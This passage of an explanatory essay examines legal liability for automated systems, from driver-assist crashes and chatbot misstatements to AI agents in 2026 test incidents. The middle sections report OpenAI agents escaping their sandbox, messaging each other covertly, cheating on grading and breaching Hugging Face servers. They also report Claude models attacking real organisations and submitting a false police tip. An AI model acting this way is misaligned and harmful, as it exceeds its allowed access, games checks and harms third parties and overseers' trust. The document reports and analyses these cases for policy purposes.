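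In one type of crash, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver steered into a pedestrian, so only the second made a mistake. In the other type, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made mistakes. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

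Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found that people judged a crash more harshly if automation had caused it than if a human had. The leniency toward machines that Awad and colleagues observed may therefore appear mainly when people can also blame a human, as they could in Tempe and Key Largo.

The Florida jury's division of fault fits this pattern, but it is poor evidence of bias. McGee had sped up while looking for his phone, and an unbiased jury might also have put most of the fault on him. Jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case, while the participants in the experiment read a short description. Still, Awad and colleagues reasonably worry that juries will put too little pressure on companies to make shared-control cars safe. They suggest that national laws may be needed to set safety standards.

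### Deciding in advance who answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach. It lets the government authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The official safety principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver meets.

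The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but she remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The car can signal her to take over, but it must give her enough time and handle the situation safely if she does not respond. Her immunity ends only when that time runs out, so an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in Tempe, could not make her responsible for the crash.

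The authorised company can be fined, ordered to correct faults or stripped of its authorisation. Hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime, for which senior managers may be personally liable. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Unlike Benavides Leon's family, an injured bystander would not have to prove a design defect.

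The Act would probably not have protected Vasquez or McGee, though. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both relied on a human to watch the road, so neither would have qualified as self-driving. The Act removes the moral crumple zone only for cars that need no supervisor. Drivers who supervise less capable systems, which are the ones that produce complacency, remain legally responsible. The Act helps these drivers mainly by banning marketing that could make people think a car drives itself when it does not. The government has said it aims to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

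### Cars with nobody in the driver's seat

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already runs driverless taxis in American cities. On November 11, 2026, California barred these cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo says nobody was hurt. By November 30 the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

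With no driver to blame, the state dealt directly with the company before anyone was injured. Both the ban and the recalls also apply to the whole fleet. This is appropriate because the cars run the same software, so a mistake by one is likely to be repeated by others, as it was at the construction site. Convicting Vasquez, by contrast, did not make any other test car safer.

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. This is a good reason to keep the cars on city streets, but it does not excuse a particular failure the company could have prevented. A ban or a recall would not compensate an injured person, who would still have to claim against Waymo. However, the company could not assign two thirds of the fault to a driver.

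## The agent incidents of 2026 and the law of liability

When there is no driver to blame for a harm, a company might try to blame the software. Two rulings on false statements by AI systems show how courts respond. Liability is harder to decide when an agent goes beyond its task and interferes with someone else's computers, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

### A chatbot's wrong advice

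In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada came close to blaming its software. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

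Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He ruled that a chatbot is part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

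Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed customers a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The link did not help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to trust one part of its website more than another. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

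The finding of carelessness is the least developed part of the ruling. Air Canada gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose another airline tests its chatbot thoroughly, and the chatbot still gets one answer in 10,000 wrong. If customers ask it 2 million questions a year, it will give 200 wrong answers, and the airline could argue each time that it had taken reasonable care.

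A court could avoid this result by judging the answer rather than the testing. An employee who misstates a written policy has usually been careless, and her employer is liable for the mistake however well it trained her. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to replace staff with software that is cheaper and also frees them from liability.

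### Google's summaries

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned a search for a German publishing house together with the word for "scam", which Google's own software had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The summary mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the linked pages connected them, and the first source listed did not mention the publisher.

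German law normally requires a search engine to act on a linked page only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. A search engine cannot check the whole internet, and people could hardly use the internet without one. The court refused to extend this protection to the summaries. Google's system had written an answer in its own words, with claims that no linked page contained. Google controls the algorithms and can compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone. People can also search the internet without summaries.

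The court also pointed out that the publisher could not have sued the people who wrote the linked pages, because they had not made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, perhaps no one would have to correct the less obvious ones. The court thus treated this possible responsibility gap as a reason to hold Google liable.

Google replied that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summaries to newspaper headlines, for which a publisher can be liable even if readers would learn the truth from the article inside. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every one.

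The judgment is a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the disputed claims but awards no damages. German law does not require fault for such an order, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. It also left open whether Google must check summaries before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained by email and through Google's online form. According to Xpert.Digital (2026), Google intends to appeal. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) discusses the judgment alongside another recent German decision as part of an emerging debate.

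The timing of the duty to check matters because Google produces so many summaries. Schneier calculates that an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year would mean 16,000 false summaries a second. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is probably lower, but people still could not check every summary in advance. A duty that begins with a complaint is easier to meet, but it leaves victims unprotected until they discover the error.

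### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Air Canada and Google had chosen to offer their systems to the public, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company did not intend to release. Each agent was supposed to solve difficult hacking exercises alone and without internet access, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems.

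Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. None of this improved their test scores. Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating in an easier way, but they wrongly believed the grading program would also check their method.

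OpenAI had warning signs, though it had not foreseen an attack on Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team repaired it and closed some gaps, but the people leading the response did not know how important the message board was, and the tests resumed.

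The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face publicly reported the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, a day after another alarm, and announced it on July 21.

The logs contain the agents' chains of thought. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky but would serve the goal. Another had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part, and one described the activity as "clearly unethical".

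OpenAI also found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating during training, which may have encouraged the behaviour. The problem was made worse because many exercises in the test may have had no solution. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed on the message board were among these 198.

OpenAI already had software that checks chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but had not used it on these tests. It estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI may have had the benefit of hindsight in developing that version, since it improved its monitoring during the investigation.

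### Anthropic's search of its own records

The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In each case, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

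The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued its attack. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious program would be wrong on the real internet, but convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published one. Fifteen real computers downloaded and ran the program. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

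At first Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Its later account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), puts more of the blame on the models and adds a fourth case, which the first search missed and which came to light in August. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited the record of its run to make it clearer that the situation was real. It describes Claude's actions as misaligned but found no attempt to conceal them.

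A mistaken belief about internet access cannot explain every case, because the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, such as Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. The tip went to spam and never reached the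 police.

| Event | When it happened | When the company found or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Found in August |
| The earliest of Anthropic's first three cases | April | Found on July 24 |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission | May 26 | A team noticed in late May, but the wider investigation began on July 19 |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | July 11 | Traced to OpenAI on July 20 |
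| Claude sends the false tip | July 18 | Anthropic told the police on October 7 |

The companies had logs of all these events but did not read them in time. Two of the organisations that Claude had attacked learned of the attacks only when Anthropic contacted them. If Anthropic had not searched its records, they might never have known they had a claim against anyone.

Both companies have changed how they run tests. OpenAI now monitors the chains of thought of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff must pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop and ask when a task is impossible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. According to *Anthropic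 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### Hacking without intent

A person who broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test could face criminal charges. But the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in. One agent called the attack arguably unauthorised. A prosecutor could use such a statement as evidence of a person's intent, but a court cannot convict an agent. The law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something for which a person would face prosecution, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

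This is a problem for the Trump administration, which prefers to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules. But Weil's warning does not apply to every case, because a company can owe damages for harm it did not intend. A victim would have no claim only if the other grounds for liability also failed, for instance because the company had taken reasonable care.

Requiring intent can also reward a company for not monitoring its agents. If staff read an agent's logs, see an attack on another company and let it continue, a prosecutor can argue that they intended the result. The prosecutor has a much weaker case if they never read the logs. Negligence law does not have this effect, because failing to check the logs can itself be careless.

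Schneier's comparison with human agents suggests another way to make companies pay. Employers are often liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs, even by forbidden means. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver obstructed a rival's bus against his employer's instructions, and the company was held liable for the damage. OpenAI's agents also used forbidden means to complete an assigned task. But the rule applies only if the employee committed a wrong, and the law does not treat software as able to commit one. A court would have to extend the rule by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it.

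### Negligence and the companies' own reports

Hugging Face would probably have a good claim for negligence against OpenAI. Under a test Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, it is careless to omit a precaution if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose it costs $1,000 to check whether a test computer is connected to the internet. If the check would prevent a 1% chance of a break-in costing $500,000, it prevents an average loss of $5,000, so omitting it is careless.

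Anthropic acknowledges that checking internet access beforehand could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. OpenAI already owned the monitoring software and had seen agents reach the internet without permission weeks earlier. It had reason to expect harm like the attack on Hugging Face, though it could not have known the target.

In its technical report of August 26, as quoted by Axios, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". A lawyer for Hugging Face would much prefer the second wording, because it suggests that OpenAI failed to do something it ought to have done.

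Such openness can therefore be expensive. US law keeps the NTSB's crash reports out of lawsuits over damages, but a company's own findings have no such general protection. Alabama's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena. Companies may publish less unless they are required to report incidents. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays.

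A negligence claim also requires a loss. The Philadelphia police never read the tip, so they would have little to claim, however careless the test was. If the tip had sent detectives after an innocent man, the same carelessness could have made Anthropic liable for large damages.

### Strict liability and limits on hacking ability

Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under negligence, the victims bear the risk that remains. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would move it to developers by making them liable even if they took reasonable care. Courts would then not have to decide whether a developer monitored its model well enough, which is difficult when even the developer does not fully understand the model.

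Strict liability could also discourage useful safety tests. Suppose a test would cause outsiders an average loss of $300,000 even after every reasonable precaution. It is worth $200,000 to the developer and $1 million to the public, because it shows which safeguards the model needs. Society would gain from the test, but a developer that had to pay the losses would be $100,000 worse off and might not run it. Lawmakers could deal with this by requiring inspection before release, so that a developer could not save money by skipping it.

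A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. This standard resembles negligence but specifies the precaution in advance. It is difficult to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. Without such tests, a developer may not know which limits a model needs. The bill would also be of little use in a case like the one in Philadelphia, where Claude only filled in a public form.

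California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Under this law, the maker of Matthias's lift could not escape liability merely because the lift had changed its own program. But the maker could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, and the victim would still need a ground for the claim, such as negligence. AB 316 therefore does not solve the problem that Weil describes.

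The table compares the rules on which a claim or prosecution could rest.

| Rule | What someone must prove | OpenAI at Hugging Face | A careful developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US hacking law | Intent | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused a loss | Probably liable | Not liable |
| Hawley-Murphy bill | A failure to limit hacking skills reasonably | Unclear | Probably not liable |
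| Draft CLAIM Act | Harm caused by the developer's AI | Liable | Liable |

### Developers, users and ownerless agents

OpenAI both built and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no other company could share the blame. Usually a business rents a model from a developer and gives it a task. If the agent then harms a stranger, the business may blame the model and the developer may blame the instructions. The law could let the victim claim full damages from either company and leave the two to divide the cost by contract. The victim would then not have to work out what happened inside a system that neither company owns alone.

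Some agents may have no identifiable owner. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose classifying AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them, the way medieval English law classified dogs and their wild relatives. A city's chatbot is like a Pomeranian, while a system that ranks emergency patients is more like a pit bull, which needs stricter control but still has an owner. An open model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf.

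Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but OpenAI owned the agents and ran them on its own systems, so they were more like a pit bull whose owner had left the gate open. The wolf category suits agents that earn their own money and create more agents after their makers have lost control. By then there may be nobody to sue, so the law has to impose duties on the owner before the agent gets away.

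### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union has had rules on liability for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes. The updated Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

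Suppose a family buys an agent to run their heating. While they are away in January, it turns off the boiler, and the pipes burst. The family has to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but the logs are on the manufacturer's servers. If the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the agent was defective.

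Even with the logs, an expert may not be able to explain why a neural network turned off the boiler. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the family only has to show that a defect, or its connection to the damage, is likely. The court must then presume what the family has shown to be likely, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. This rule will help claimants most in countries whose courts normally require near certainty, and less where they already win by showing that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

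The manufacturer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Its own staff's knowledge does not matter, so a manufacturer that merely failed to foresee a discoverable defect has no defence. For example, a manufacturer could hardly argue that emergent misalignment was undiscoverable after researchers reported it in February 2025. The relevant knowledge also includes discoveries made while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates, so new research can end the defence after the sale.

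Much will depend on what courts regard as the defect. No test could have identified the exact day on which the agent would turn off this family's boiler. If that single mistake is the defect, the defence could excuse most failures of AI systems. If the defect is a tendency to turn off heating in freezing weather, the manufacturer could have found it by simulating a few hundred winter days. The second interpretation is more sensible because a defect is a property of the product, and the tendency is such a property. Member states may withdraw the defence for some types of product.

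The directive would probably not have helped the organisations that agents attacked in 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data that they do not use exclusively for work. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim, and OpenAI had not put its research model on the market. Ms Okafor could not use the directive to challenge a refused loan either, because it does not cover cases that involve only financial loss or discrimination.

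### The dispute over an AI liability law

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have filled part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims under national law, so companies as well as individuals could have used it. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. Victims would still have had to prove the fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

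In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, saying people would hold the manufacturer liable, not call the charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

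The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. It has reportedly questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The parliamentarian Axel Voss is dissatisfied with how the Commission has enforced the Act.

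Even vigorous enforcement would not compensate victims such as Hugging Face, because they would not receive the money from a fine. LG München I noted that the AI Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority but leaves other legal claims to other laws. A better argument against a new directive is that the new product rules are still untested in court. Companies can also already sue for negligence under national law, though negligence may be hard to prove.

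The phone charger is a weak argument for a new law, because the Product Liability Directive already covers chargers and will soon cover AI products that people use at home. Van Sparrentak's case for a new law is stronger when applied to AI companies' tests. A customer can decide whether an agent is worth the risk, but Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test and did not know it was taking place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.
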